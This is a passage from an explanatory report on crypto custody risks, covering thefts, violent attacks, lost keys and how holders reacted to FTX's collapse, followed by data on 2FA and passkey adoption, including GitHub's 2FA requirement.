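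| 2025 without Bybit | $713 million | $1.91 billion | 37% |

The Bybit theft alone made up 44% of everything stolen in 2025, by coincidence the same as the personal-wallet share for 2024.

The Bybit theft would have lowered individuals' share of the total in 2025 even if thefts from individuals had not fallen, so the drop from 44% to 21% does not show that self-custody became twice as safe. The remaining 79% includes thefts from decentralised finance, in which people lend and trade through programs that run on a blockchain, so not all of it came from exchange customers.

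Thieves are often after private keys, whether they target exchanges or individuals. According to The Block, attacks that compromised the private keys of centralised services accounted for 88% of the amount stolen in the first quarter of 2025, when thieves robbed Bybit. Moving coins to an exchange makes the exchange responsible for protecting the key, and its professional security team is probably better at that than most individuals. But the team also guards billions of dollars, enough to justify a months-long campaign with fake interviews, which few people with $800 in a wallet will ever attract.

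### Violence against owners

Some thieves force owners to hand over their coins, in what the industry calls wrench attacks. The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026) reports Chainalysis's totals of $58 million in 2025, a record, and more than $30 million in the first half of 2026. Garcia describes such attacks as part of the personal-wallet figure, in which case they made up about 8% of that figure in 2025.

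Counting failed attempts, such as unpaid ransoms and blocked transfers, raises the totals considerably, to $316 million in 2024, $180 million in 2025 and $107 million in the first half of 2026. Attackers succeeded in 67% of attempts in 2024 but only 26% in the first half of 2026. Chainalysis attributes the fall to a wave of less carefully targeted attacks in France.

A data leak probably started that wave. Prosecutors allege that a French tax official stole and sold files on wealthy crypto holders, including their names, addresses and holdings. Chainalysis knew of 30 violent incidents in France in the first half of 2026, up from 19 in all of 2025. France's interior minister said in late June that the authorities had documented more than 70, so the public record seems to miss many cases, even of kidnappings and home invasions.

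It's unclear how much of this risk of physical attack is specific to self-custody. An attacker can also force someone to log in to an exchange, and a tax file lists a person's holdings wherever they are kept. However, an exchange can delay or refuse a suspicious withdrawal, while nobody can stop a payment that an owner signs at knifepoint. Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis warned that boasting about crypto profits suggests you may own a hardware wallet and makes you a physical target.

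Users risk physical harm as well as money. In 2025, kidnappers cut off a finger of the co-founder of a Paris wallet company. About a quarter or more of such attacks in early 2026 were aimed at the owner's relatives or acquaintances, who never chose how the coins were stored. An owner who counts only the coins at stake will underestimate the damage, though the chance of being attacked is presumably tiny for someone with a small holding who isn't known to own coins.

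### Coins lost with their keys

The $713 million leaves out coins whose owners lost both the wallet and the recovery phrase, so it underestimates how much people lose in self-custody.

Lost keys are very hard to count. When a thief empties a wallet, the blockchain records a payment, which an analyst may be able to link to other thefts. When an owner throws away an old laptop that held the only copy of a key, the blockchain records nothing, and the coins look the same as coins someone is saving for retirement. An analyst can count the coins that haven't moved for, say, ten years, but has to guess how many of them are lost. If some of those coins later move, the analyst learns that they weren't lost, but the blockchain offers no way to confirm that the others are.

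The losses are also hard to value. Someone who lost the key to ten bitcoins in 2014 lost around $5,650 at the Mt. Gox price, and may not have thought the coins worth much trouble to recover. At the November 2026 price, those ten bitcoins would be worth $774,000. An estimate at current prices would make past owners look far more careless than they were, because many lost their keys when they had much less reason to guard them.

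Exchanges can lose keys too. *Two Bosses of the Same Crypto Exchange Vanished* (Fanone, 2026), an article in a personal newsletter, describes Zondacrypto, a Polish exchange that claimed 1.3 million customers. Its founder disappeared. The next boss said that only the founder could reach about $330 million of the exchange's money, and then disappeared as well. Customers couldn't withdraw, and Polish prosecutors are investigating. The key may be lost, or someone may have taken the money. Either way, customers who had avoided looking after their own recovery phrases depended on one person who may have had the only copy of the exchange's key.

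### Why nobody can give a clean loss rate

A loss rate is total losses divided by either the number of people at risk or the value of their holdings. Neither number is well known for exchanges or for self-custody.

Exchanges publish user counts, but these can be misleading. Liu and colleagues cite 280 million users for Binance in July 2025 and more than five million for FTX. Dividing the sums stolen or diverted by those counts gives about $22.50 per Binance user and a little under $1,800 per FTX user. The $8,900 per victim for personal wallets is much higher, but it is averaged only over people who were robbed, while the exchange figures are averaged over all users. Binance's customers also got their money back, so their average loss of coins was zero. And many registered users may have an empty account, or accounts at several exchanges.

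The risk of self-custody is even harder to measure, because anyone can create a wallet without telling a company. One person may have a dozen wallets, and a couple may share one. Chainalysis found more victims per 100,000 wallets on Ethereum and Tron than on Base and Solana, but those rates don't give the risk to a person. Surveys can't easily measure that risk either, since Liu and colleagues found people who believed they held their own keys but were using an exchange.

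We can work out how many owners and how much value in self-custody would match the 0.5% yearly chance of loss assumed in the earlier example. If 80,000 people were robbed in 2025, that would be 0.5% of 16 million owners, so the risk of theft would be lower if there were more owners and higher if there were fewer. By value, the $713 million stolen that year is 0.5% of about $143 billion, but the $1.5 billion stolen the year before is 0.5% of $300 billion. Even with a perfect figure for the value held, the estimated rate could double or halve depending on the year.

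Exchange losses are also more likely to be reported. A large exchange can hardly hide a theft that stops withdrawals for millions of people, but someone who loses $200 to a fake website has little reason to tell anyone. Better reporting would raise the estimate of self-custody losses even if actual losses stayed the same.

Losses on exchanges are hard to estimate, mainly because most of the money is lost in a few big incidents. In 2025 the three largest hacks accounted for 69% of all losses from services. Suppose each exchange has a 2% chance per year of a failure that wipes out its customers. A customer who stays for ten years has an 82% chance of seeing no failure, and could easily conclude that the risk is negligible. A researcher who follows 20 exchanges for five years would expect two failures, but has a 13% chance of seeing none and a 14% chance of seeing four or more. The researcher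 could therefore estimate the yearly risk at zero, or at 4% or more, when the true figure is 2%.

That calculation treats failures as independent, which is generous. The FBI blames North Korea for both the Bybit and the Binance thefts, and a technique that works on one exchange may work on another. If failures come in clusters, several quiet years are even weaker evidence about the risk. The answer depends on what counts as a failure. Counting every big theft would put Binance at the top of the list for 2026, while counting only customers' losses would leave it out and include Zondacrypto, a much smaller exchange.

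## What did crypto holders do after FTX collapsed?

FTX, one of the largest crypto exchanges, collapsed in November 2022 when it couldn't return customers' money that it had passed to a sister firm. Customers of other exchanges could do little to check whether theirs was doing the same, which gave them a reason to consider self-custody. If news of a danger is enough to make people switch to a safer option, many of them should have switched in the months that followed.

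### The withdrawals of November 2022

People withdrew coins from exchanges. The data firm Glassnode estimated that investors were moving 106,000 bitcoin a month to self-custody, according to the crypto news site Forkast, a pace comparable to only three earlier periods, all since 2020. Most of that seems to have left in a single week, since Glassnode's *The Fall of FTX* reports that exchange balances fell by 72,900 bitcoin over seven days. A week later the monthly rate had reached a record 172,700 bitcoin, according to Glassnode's *Uncertainty Amongst Whales and Old Hands*. At about $16,500 a coin, that was worth nearly $3 billion.

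Many in the industry expected a lasting change. Glassnode thought the collapse would probably shift people's preference towards assets that don't depend on a company. Changpeng Zhao, then head of Binance, called self-custody "a fundamental human right" but warned that mistakes could be costly. Traders bet on the same outcome by bidding up the tokens of decentralised exchanges. Trezor, which makes hardware wallets, claimed that its sales rose 300% in the week after the news. Fidelity Digital Assets' *Research Round-Up* repeats that figure.

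The withdrawal figures are uncertain. Forkast also cites IntoTheBlock, another data firm, which put the week's net outflow at only 7,680 bitcoin. A third firm, CryptoQuant, counted 742,401 bitcoin withdrawn in a week, without subtracting deposits. Each firm has to judge which addresses belong to exchanges, and none can tell from the blockchain alone whether a withdrawal went to the customer's own hardware wallet or to another company.

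Glassnode's breakdown by size of holder has a similar problem. Holders with less than one bitcoin added 33,700 coins that week, those with one to ten added 48,700, and those with ten to a thousand added 78,000. Together they gained more than twice what exchanges lost, so many of the coins must have come from other holders. The very largest holders were soon sending exchanges a net 5,000 to 7,000 bitcoin a day. While bitcoin was leaving exchanges overall, people were also sending them stablecoins, whose issuers aim to keep them worth a dollar. Exchanges took in over $1 billion of these on 10 November alone.

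Exchange balances stayed low for months. ForkLog's *Glassnode*, a summary of data from the firm of that name, reports that exchanges' share of all bitcoin fell to 11.7%, the lowest since February 2018. But Cryptonewz's *Bitcoin Held on Binance Surges to Record High of 692K BTC* (2023) describes a rebound at Binance, the biggest exchange, in April 2023. Binance gained 52,000 bitcoin in four weeks while exchanges as a whole gained 27,000, so the others together lost about 25,000. By August 2023, exchange reserves had hit a five-year low, according to Unchained.

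### Tracking the same users before and after

Coin totals can't show whether the typical customer switched. *From CeFi to DeFi* (Ding, Ding and Lin, 2025) examines whether customers of ordinary exchanges moved to decentralised ones by looking at individual users on Ethereum, the blockchain that hosted most decentralised trading at the time.

On a decentralised exchange, a program on the blockchain holds a pool of two coins and swaps one for the other. Traders pay from their own wallets and receive the other coin in the same step, so no company ever holds their money. In the most common design, the program sets the price by keeping the product of the two balances constant. Suppose a pool has 100 ether (Ethereum's own coin) and 200,000 dollar coins, a product of 20 million. If a trader takes out one ether, the pool needs about 202,020 dollar coins to keep that product with the remaining 99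 ether. The trader therefore pays about $2,020 instead of the quoted $2,000. This extra cost, called slippage, is small in a large pool. Traders also need a wallet and must keep its recovery phrase safe.

Anyone can open as many wallets as they like, so the researchers had to work out which ones had the same owner. They started with 1,114 known exchange addresses and traced 32 million wallets connected to them. An exchange gives each customer a personal deposit address, so two wallets that send funds to the same one probably belong to one person. If wallets A and B share a deposit address at one exchange, and B and C share one at another, the method assigns all three to one user. To avoid false links, the researchers dropped wallets connected to more than 50 deposit addresses, which are probably bots or businesses. This left about 8 million users, from which they drew a sample of 400,000.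 Their main results cover 37,459 who stayed active from July 2022 to June 2023.

Ding and colleagues then classed users as exposed if, just before the collapse, they had more than $100 on exchanges and this made up over half of their crypto. Everyone else was a potential control. The researchers left out people who kept most of their assets at FTX, because they had lost money as well as trust. They matched exposed users to controls with a similar total balance, length of experience, number of past transactions, and history of using exchanges and decentralised finance.

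Matching can't remove the effects of everything else that happened that winter, such as falling prices. The researchers therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which subtracts the change in the control group from the change in the exposed group. If exposed users went from 2.0 exchange transactions a month to 1.5 while controls went from 2.0 to 1.9, the estimated effect of the collapse would be a fall of 0.4 transactions a month. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same path if FTX had survived. Their parallel movement before the collapse gives this assumption some support, but the data include only four months from that period.

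In November, the exposed users' exchange transactions fell by 0.43 relative to controls, or 22.6% of the average of 1.89 a month. Their transactions returned to normal within about three months. Their use of decentralised exchanges fell by 0.128 transactions a month, or about 20% of the average of 0.65, and stayed down. It would have risen if they had migrated to those exchanges as predicted.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The controls had read the same news and many of them also used exchanges, so part of the 20% gap could come from controls trading more on decentralised exchanges. The recovery was also measured only among users who stayed. Of the 119,109 exchange users for whom Ding and colleagues give simple before-and-after counts, 42,263 (35%) became inactive or left the market. Some may have been scared off by FTX's collapse, and others may have grown tired of losing money as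 prices fell.

In the same counts, few exchange users tried decentralised finance for the first time. Of the 70,602 who had never used it, 8% started after the collapse and 44% left or became inactive. Of the 48,507 who had used it before, 52% carried on and 22% left. Overall, the number of these exchange users active in decentralised finance fell from 48,507 to 30,681.

After FTX collapsed, exchange customers who had used decentralised finance before raised the share of their crypto in their own wallets by 1.3 percentage points relative to customers who hadn't. They also made more transactions on ordinary exchanges. The researchers interpret the shift to private wallets as a sign that people who understand self-custody value it more. That may be right, but 1.3 points is a small response to such a large fraud, especially from the people best equipped to respond.

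### Larger exchanges and proof of reserves

Customers who kept trading changed where they traded. People who had used small exchanges became 4.9 percentage points less likely to trade on a small exchange in a given month, relative to controls, and 0.7 points more likely to trade on a large one. Ding and colleagues also followed 30 exchanges and found that the three that ranked highest before the collapse gained about 0.9 percentage points of market share on average, a large gain given that the average exchange has 3.3%.

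Customers also seem to have favored exchanges that published a proof of reserves soon after the collapse. Trading fell at first on both kinds of exchange. It then recovered by 0.33 transactions per user per month on those that had published, and fell by a further 0.59 on those that hadn't.

Ding and colleagues think customers were trusting the wrong signals, because FTX had itself been the second- or third-largest exchange and a proof of reserves usually leaves out what the exchange owes. Their view of size seems a little harsh, since a large company is more likely to be able to replace stolen coins, as Binance did after the $6.3 billion theft. But size is very weak evidence that the people in charge are honest, and dishonesty was the problem at FTX.

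It is also hard to tell how much the proofs themselves mattered. Binance, which handled about 44% of trading, published one, so a move to Binance for any reason counts as a move towards disclosure. Among the 30 exchanges, publishing a proof made no clear difference to market share except for the top-ranked ones. Coinbase is classed as disclosing nothing, although Liu and colleagues treat it as one of the safer choices because it files regular financial statements, including its liabilities, with the SEC. A customer who moved to Coinbase for that reason would therefore be counted as ignoring disclosure.

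### Telling people about the alternative

Ding and colleagues suspected that customers stayed because they didn't know about decentralised exchanges. In August 2025 they tested this on 823 Americans who had traded crypto. All of them read that they had $2,000 on Binance and that FTX had gone bankrupt a month earlier, losing all its customers' deposits. A control group read nothing more. One group also read that FTX's founder had misused customers' assets, another read a short description of decentralised exchanges, and a third read both. All participants then chose what to do.

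| What participants read | Move to a decentralised exchange | Stay with an ordinary exchange | Stop trading | Not sure |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Only that FTX had failed | 15.9% | 57.1% | 13.2% | 13.8% |
| Also why it failed | 19.2% | 58.0% | 13.4% | 9.4% |
| Also what a decentralised exchange is | 47.6% | 38.3% | 9.2% | 4.9% |
| Both | 43.0% | 37.0% | 12.3% | 7.7% |

Describing decentralised exchanges raised the share who chose one by 31.7 percentage points. Explaining why FTX failed made only a 3.3-point difference, which could easily be chance. The explanation may even have reassured people that the trouble lay with one dishonest man and not with letting a company hold the coins. Of those who learned about the founder, 12.4% said they made their choice because all exchanges have problems, compared with 20.1% of those who didn't get the explanation.

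Participants also responded less to the information if they thought switching would be a lot of trouble. The effect of receiving both descriptions was 10 points smaller for each standard deviation of expected trouble. Canceling the effect would take 2.7 standard deviations, which almost nobody reported. Attitudes to risk made no measurable difference.

In practice, the same information would probably have an effect far smaller than 31.7 points. The choice was hypothetical, so nobody had to install a wallet or write down a recovery phrase. Participants read that they would keep control of their assets throughout, and the only drawback listed was that these exchanges can be harder to learn and set up at first. The description left out that losing a recovery phrase can mean losing everything, and that the programs can have flaws.

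In an earlier, much smaller study, a less flattering description of decentralised exchanges had less effect. Zhou and Shen (2022), in *Toward Understanding the Use of Centralized Exchanges for Decentralized Cryptocurrency*, interviewed 15 Chinese exchange users a few months before FTX failed. Thirteen had only used ordinary exchanges. The researchers told participants that decentralised exchanges were anonymous and free of regulation but charged higher fees, and only a few then preferred them. Others objected to the fees, the technical instructions or the slippage. Some saw no use for decentralisation, and one thought the state could see everything either way.

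### What holders say they did

Liu and colleagues interviewed 22 American crypto users about their own behaviour, finishing in September 2023, and then surveyed 430 more by October 2024. Seven of the interviewees and about a quarter of the survey respondents had used FTX.

After FTX collapsed, more than half of the interviewees felt less secure about leaving coins on an exchange, mostly because they now saw that exchanges control the funds. About half felt better about self-custody. Survey respondents showed the same pattern, with a large difference between the two kinds of wallet. A few trusted exchanges more because they expected regulators to step in.

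Of the 280 survey respondents who had heard of FTX's collapse, 70.7% moved none of their crypto afterwards, where "moving" included selling some and withdrawing the cash. Liu and colleagues asked those who moved nothing to rank their reasons. The top reason was that they held too little to bother, followed by trust in the self-custody wallet they already used, then trust in their exchange. An interviewee with a small holding was "comfortable with the risk of it being in a custodial wallet". Others mentioned laziness, transfer fees or not knowing where would be safer.

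Some of this trust was mistaken, since 16.9% of those whose main reason was trust in their self-custody wallet didn't have one. Only 35.3% of all respondents knew that with exchange custody the company holds the private key. Another 28.1% thought they and the company both held it, 18.1% thought they held it themselves, and the rest didn't know. Among former FTX customers, only 58.5% knew that the FTX wallet was custodial. Product names may add to the confusion, since Coinbase runs an exchange and also offers a self-custody wallet called Coinbase Wallet.

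People who moved their funds often left crypto. The most common transfer, reported by 24.7% of them, was selling on Coinbase and sending the money to a bank. Among movers who had only ever used exchanges, 83.3% sent money to a bank, and nine in ten of those sent it only to a bank. Only about 82 people in the survey moved anything, so these percentages are based on small numbers.

Self-custody gained some users. Coinbase's exchange was the most popular new choice, but MetaMask, a browser and phone wallet, and Ledger, a hardware wallet, were also among the most popular. But only 17.4% of the people who adopted a new self-custody wallet had never used one before. In the interviews, everyone who moved coins from an exchange to self-custody used a wallet they already had.

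These answers rely on memories up to two years old, and Liu and colleagues discarded 306 of their 777 responses for factual errors such as impossible dates. They also measured trust only among respondents who could correctly identify their wallet type, while the 70.7% covers everyone who had heard of the collapse. This difference in samples probably doesn't explain the gap between losing trust and acting on it, because respondents who understood their wallets were no more likely to move their crypto than those who didn't.

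### Large outflows and little switching

Glassnode's record outflow is compatible with these two studies, mainly because Glassnode counted coins and the studies counted people. In Ding and colleagues' data, the average exchange balance was about $58,000 and the median was $600, so a few large accounts held most of the money. If an exchange had 990 customers with $600 each and ten with $1 million each, losing one of the ten would cost it about 9% of its coins but only 0.1% of its customers.

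The flows to small wallets needn't mean that many people switched either. The 33,700 bitcoin that the smallest holders added in the worst week were worth about $556 million. If all of it had come off exchanges at $1,000 per person, around 556,000 people would have moved bitcoin, or roughly one for every nine customers of FTX alone. And if 29% of the customers who knew about FTX moved something, as in Liu and colleagues' survey, that is enough people to cause a run even if most stay put.

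The sources also track different things. Glassnode's headline figures are for bitcoin, while Ding and colleagues measured trading on Ethereum. A person who moved bitcoin to a hardware wallet and left it there would add to Glassnode's outflow without ever appearing on a decentralised exchange. Ding and colleagues' method links wallets through their deposits to exchanges, so someone who withdrew ether to a new wallet and never deposited to an exchange again might look like a user who had quit. They may therefore have missed some people who moved to self-custody. But traders didn't move to decentralised exchanges in large numbers, since those exchanges' share of trading stayed at about 10%.

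### Where people keep their coins now

*Experiences with Crypto Assets in the U.S. Population* (Carman, Chin and colleagues, 2026), by economists at the SEC, has the best current figures. It uses a nationally representative survey of 5,550 adults in July 2025, of whom 9.2% owned crypto. Among current owners and people who had traded in the past year, 48.9% had used an exchange to hold crypto during that year and 20.4% had held their own keys. Some did both, and others owned only funds that track a coin's price. 18.0% didn't know whether they had held their own keys.

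Surveys of volunteers recruited online give much higher figures for self-custody, partly because they attract keener users and partly because their questions differ. Tangem, which makes hardware wallets, paid for one of these surveys, *New Research* (2026).

| Survey | Who answered | Self-custody | Exchange |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Carman and colleagues | Representative US sample | 20.4% held their own keys in the past year | 48.9% in the past year |
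| Tangem | US crypto users | 33% use a cold wallet, which keeps keys offline | 88% |
| Ding and colleagues | US crypto traders recruited online | 56% keep at least some crypto in their own wallet | Not comparable |
| Liu and colleagues | US crypto users recruited online | 68% have used a self-custody wallet | 96% have used one |

All of these figures are shares of people, so they don't show what proportion of coins is in self-custody. None comes with a comparable figure from before the collapse, so they also can't show whether FTX changed anything.

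Tangem's survey found that 66% of users think self-custody is important. The most common reason for not having a cold wallet was seeing no need for one (32%), ahead of complexity (19%) and cost (17%). Tangem concludes that people need more education, but it sells cold wallets and has an interest in that conclusion. It points out that experts are 53 percentage points more likely to own one than people who know nothing about wallets, but people also learn about wallets by buying one.

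The SEC survey gives some reason for caution about self-custody, since about one in ten current and past owners said they had lost a private key. The average owner first bought crypto four or five years earlier, so that is about 2% of owners a year, four times the loss rate assumed for self-custody in the earlier invented example. Some may have restored the wallet from its recovery phrase or lost only a few dollars, and others may have meant an exchange password, since many people misunderstand keys. But if even half of these reports were real losses, keeping a small sum on an exchange would look more sensible than advocates of self-custody suggest.

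### Which explanations fit

Small holdings are the most natural explanation for why people did nothing. Carman and colleagues found that 49.8% of owners have $1,000 or less in crypto. Under the earlier break-even rule and its invented costs, someone with $1,000 should buy a hardware wallet only if they think the exchange has more than a 6.5% chance of failing each year. For someone who already has a wallet and would spend only $5 worth of time and fees on the transfer, the threshold is about 1%. This would explain why most people who moved coins to self-custody had used it before.

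People's stated reasons may still be excuses. If people were weighing the stakes, those with more to lose should have moved their crypto more often, but Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in behaviour between respondents with more than $1,000 and those with less. This is weak evidence, because most of those with more than $1,000 held under $10,000, and moving may not have been worth the trouble for them either.

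Wrong beliefs also played a part, mainly wrong beliefs about the alternatives. Participants in the experiment already knew that an exchange had failed. They changed their choices after learning that another kind of exchange existed, but not after learning why the first one had failed. Outside the experiment, knowledge had much less effect. Experienced users moved only 1.3 percentage points more of their holdings, and people who understood who held their keys moved no more often than people who didn't. Information probably gets people to consider the safer option but doesn't get most of them to do the work of adopting it.

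Inertia could explain both the quick return to exchanges and the preference for wallets people already had. So could rational rejection, since a familiar wallet takes less effort. Neither study can distinguish between these explanations, because neither moved people to self-custody by default and then left them free to go back. The studies didn't test limited effort or habituation directly, although interviewees who had seen many exchanges collapse said FTX hadn't changed their minds. Most of them already distrusted exchanges.

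The break-even rule compares two ways of keeping crypto, but many frightened customers chose neither. Selling the coins and moving the money to a bank account removes both the risk of losing a recovery phrase and the risk of another FTX, and exchange users already know how to use a bank account. However, sellers give up the chance that the coins will rise in value, which is the most common reason American owners give for having them.

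## How many people use stronger sign-in when it is optional, and when it is required?

After FTX collapsed, exchange customers had to decide for themselves whether to move their coins, and most didn't. Websites have more control over how people sign in. A site can leave 2FA or passkeys in a settings menu, prompt people to use them, switch them on by default, or require them. GitHub first made 2FA optional and later required it.

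### When people have to find it themselves

GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, has offered 2FA in some form since 2013 (Rashid, 2022, *GitHub to Developers*). In May 2022, GitHub's *Software security starts with the developer* reported that about 16.5% of active GitHub users had turned it on. The share was 6.44% on npm, GitHub's registry of JavaScript packages. In 2018, seven years after Google introduced 2FA for Gmail, fewer than 10% of active Gmail accounts used it.

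Ignorance probably doesn't explain the GitHub figure, since developers know more about computer security than most people. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey in which 87% of security professionals knew about passkeys but 43% still signed in to work with a password. Yubico and Okta, which ran the survey, both sell stronger sign-in. Employees also rarely choose how they sign in at work, so the 43% partly reflects employers' decisions.

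Leaving 2FA off may have made sense for developers themselves, because if an attacker takes over a developer's account and adds malicious code to their software, most of the damage falls on the people who install it.

In an invented example, a developer has a 1% chance per year of losing an account to an attacker, and 2FA halves it. A takeover would cost the developer $500 and the people who install the code $50,000 in total. By the earlier break-even rule, 2FA saves the developer $2.50 a year, and the developer and users together $252.50. If typing codes takes $20 worth of the developer's time a year, the developer is right to refuse 2FA, but GitHub has a good reason to require it.

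### How GitHub introduced its requirement

In that announcement, GitHub said that everyone who contributes code to the site would need 2FA by the end of 2023. It had started with npm, requiring 2FA for maintainers of the 100 most important packages in February 2022, and planned to extend the requirement to maintainers of the top 500 at the end of May.

For the main site, GitHub grouped people by how much damage an attacker could do with their accounts. GitHub's *Raising the bar for software security* (2022) lists the criteria, which covered people who had published apps or packages or issued a software release, administrators of organisations, and contributors to critical projects or to roughly the top four million repositories. The company didn't tell people which group they were in.

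The first small groups started on 13 March 2023. After each group, GitHub planned to check how many people had set up 2FA, how many had lost access to their accounts and how many had asked for help, and then adjust the size and timing of later groups.

Everyone in a group went through the same steps, which GitHub's *Raising the bar for software security* (2023) describes:

1. GitHub emailed the person about 45 days before the deadline. Reminders appeared on the site, but nothing else changed.
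2. After the deadline, the site asked the person to turn on 2FA on their first visit each day. They could put this off once a day for up to a week.
3. After that week, they couldn't use the site until they turned on 2FA.
4. Twenty-eight days after they turned it on, the site asked them to use their second proof again, to check that it worked.

The grace week began only when the person first visited after the deadline. A developer emailed on 1 May would have a deadline of 15 June. If they did not visit again until 1 July, they could put off 2FA until 8 July, and the check would follow on 5 August.

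People can set up 2FA wrongly without noticing, because their browser may keep them signed in for weeks. When they change computers and need a code, a badly configured app can lock them out. The check lets them find the mistake while they are still signed in and can redo the setup.

### What the 95% figure covers

GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* reports that nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 turned on 2FA. The company calls this an "opt-in rate", but contributors who didn't turn on 2FA lost access to the site.

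The 95% covers only the people GitHub told to enrol. Among all active contributors, including people who only comment on other people's projects, 2FA use rose by 54%. If it started from the previous year's 16.5%, it would have reached only about 25%. This estimate is rough because the 16.5% counts active users, not active contributors, but it does show that GitHub could get almost everyone in the chosen groups to comply while most of its users still signed in without 2FA.

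The groups were also unusually likely to comply, because GitHub chose people who published software or ran organisations, many of whom would have found it very hard to do without their accounts. Someone who visits a shopping site twice a year might shop elsewhere instead. We also can't tell what happened to the remaining 5% or so. Some may have refused or failed to set up the stronger sign-in, and others may have stopped using GitHub.

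GitHub's 2FA requirement clearly caused most of the increase in uptake among those who received it. Uptake had been low for the nine years 2FA was optional, and nothing else in 2023 would plausibly have persuaded nearly all of one selected group to enrol. It's less clear how much safer the accounts became, because GitHub's results cover enrolment and support tickets but not account takeovers.

GitHub kept texted codes available as a second proof of identity but designed the set-up process to steer people towards stronger methods. Texted codes' share of second proofs fell by almost 25% in a year. Users registered nearly 1.4 million passkeys in the months after GitHub introduced them in July 2023.

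### Support tickets and lockouts

GitHub's 2FA-related support tickets fell by a third, even though it added 2FA for millions of people. GitHub credits its earlier design work, such as letting people register both an authenticator app and a phone number so that losing one wouldn't lock them out. With the improved set-up process and passkeys, people became 47% more likely to have two or more 2FA methods.

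Recovery tickets that needed a lot of staff time fell by 54%, partly because GitHub automated some of the work. More than three-quarters of recovery requests now go through a form that collects the details and checks for signs of fraud. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that lockouts became rarer. The ticket count also leaves out anyone who gave up and opened a new account without asking for help. GitHub had planned to track lockout rates after each group, but the published results don't include them.

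GitHub says its check 28 days after 2FA setup helped 25% of users reconfigure their accounts after a mistake or a lost second proof, which gives some idea of how common mistakes were. If that means a quarter of everyone who reached the check, a great many people were heading for a lockout within a month of setup. If it means a quarter of those with a problem, the other three-quarters didn't fix it this way. Either way, a company that copied the deadline but left out the check could expect many more lockouts.

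Some people never regained access to their GitHub accounts. Each account needs its own email address, so they couldn't reuse their usual address for a new one. GitHub then let them detach the address from the old account. Their past contributions could then count towards the new account, because GitHub links contributions to an email address. But detaching the address doesn't restore access to the old account or to any private work in it.

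### Passkeys are available to most people but used by fewer

Passkeys spare people the chore of typing in codes. If friction were the main obstacle, people should adopt them quickly once they can.

The best figures from companies' own records are in the *Passkey Index* (2025) from the FIDO Alliance, which develops the passkey standards and promotes passkeys. The alliance collected data confidentially from nine members, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, PayPal and TikTok, all of which had offered passkeys for one to three years. On average, 93% of their accounts could use a passkey, 36% had one, and 26% of sign-ins used one.

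A vendor's benchmark, *World Passkey Day* (2026), treats adoption as the product of the share of people who can use passkeys, the share of those who create one, and the share of their sign-ins that use it. By this method, the FIDO figures imply that 39% of eligible accounts had a passkey (36 divided by 93), and that people with one used it for about 72% of their sign-ins (26 divided by 36). The 72% figure assumes that accounts with and without passkeys sign in equally often, which may not be true. The table shows how much improving one share would raise overall adoption if the other two stayed the same.

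| Change | Eligible | Create one | Use it | Sign-ins with a passkey |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| As in 2025 | 93% | 39% | 72% | 26% |
| Every account is eligible | 100% | 39% | 72% | 28% |
| Everyone with a passkey always uses it | 93% | 39% | 100% | 36% |
| Creation matches the best rate in the benchmark | 93% | 83% | 72% | 56% |

Most of the possible gain would come from getting people to create a passkey, so making more devices compatible would do very little. The 83% is the benchmark's best case, and an ordinary site is unlikely to reach it.

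More recent figures show that passkey use is growing, but passwords still dominate. Muncaster (2026), in *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow*, reports on an analysis by the password manager company Dashlane of its own users' sign-ins between July 2025 and June 2026. It found that 57% of those users stored at least one passkey, up from 40% a year earlier, and that passkey sign-ins nearly doubled to 2.5 million a month. But passkeys accounted for only 28% of logins at Google, 18% at PayPal, 17% at Amazon and 8% at eBay. People who install a password manager probably care more about security than average, so these shares may be too high for the general public. They may also understate passkey use, because Dashlane counts only passkeys it manages and its customers may keep others on their phones.

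### Why surveys give higher numbers

People report much more passkey use than companies measure. The FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026) is based on an online survey of 11,000 adults in ten countries in April 2026. It found that 90% had heard of passkeys, 75% had enabled at least one, and 49% used them whenever possible or most of the time.

The 75% and the 36% can both be right because the first counts people and the second counts accounts. If three-quarters of people each had a passkey on four of their ten accounts, 30% of accounts would have one. The 49% is harder to reconcile with Dashlane's logins, where even Google reached only 28%. Some people may have thought they were using a passkey when they were unlocking a saved password with a fingerprint, since the two look alike. The survey also left out people who rarely go online, and 71% of participants signed in to something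 several times a day.

The FIDO Alliance (2026) estimates that 5 billion passkeys are in use worldwide, but that figure is a poor measure of how many people have replaced their passwords. One person can have dozens of passkeys and still type a password every day.

### Why a faster option still needs a prompt

According to the FIDO Alliance, passkey sign-ins at the nine companies took 8.5 seconds on average, compared with 31.2 seconds for older forms of multi-factor sign-in. Passkey sign-ins succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 63% for other methods.

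The gap probably overstates what an average person would gain by switching, because people weren't randomly assigned to passkeys. Passkey users had already managed to set one up and were probably using their own device, while users of the other methods included people trying to remember an old password. The 31.2 seconds is also the wrong comparison for someone whose browser fills in a saved password and who never has to type a code. A passkey might save that person only a few seconds, if any.

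Even someone who would save the full 22.7 seconds per sign-in has to set up the passkey first. If that takes two minutes, they get the time back after six sign-ins, which would take less than a week for someone who signs in every day but six years for someone who signs in once a year. People also have to do the setup before they can feel any benefit, usually while they are trying to do something else, such as buy shoes, and meanwhile the password still works. So even people who would be better off with a passkey can easily go years without one if nobody asks them to set it up.

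When a site prompts users to set up stronger sign-in, they don't need to know the option exists or look for it. In the FIDO Alliance survey, just under half of respondents said that when a site prompted them to set up a passkey, they did so whenever possible or most of the time. Self-reports are weak evidence, particularly in a survey by an organisation that promotes passkeys. But *World Passkey Day* also treats the prompt as the main thing to fix, advising sites where fewer than half of people enrol that the prompt's timing or design is losing users.

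A site can also create a passkey without asking the user. With a feature called Conditional Create, the site has the password manager make one in the background just after the person signs in with a saved password. The person keeps the password and gains a faster way to sign in. *World Passkey Day* reports that this increases passkey creation by up to 62%, again a best case.

### Removing the old way in

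Adding a passkey to an account does little to protect it from phishing unless the password is also disabled, because attackers can still use a fake page to collect the password. Although 26% of sign-ins use a passkey, that doesn't mean 26% of accounts are safe from phishing.

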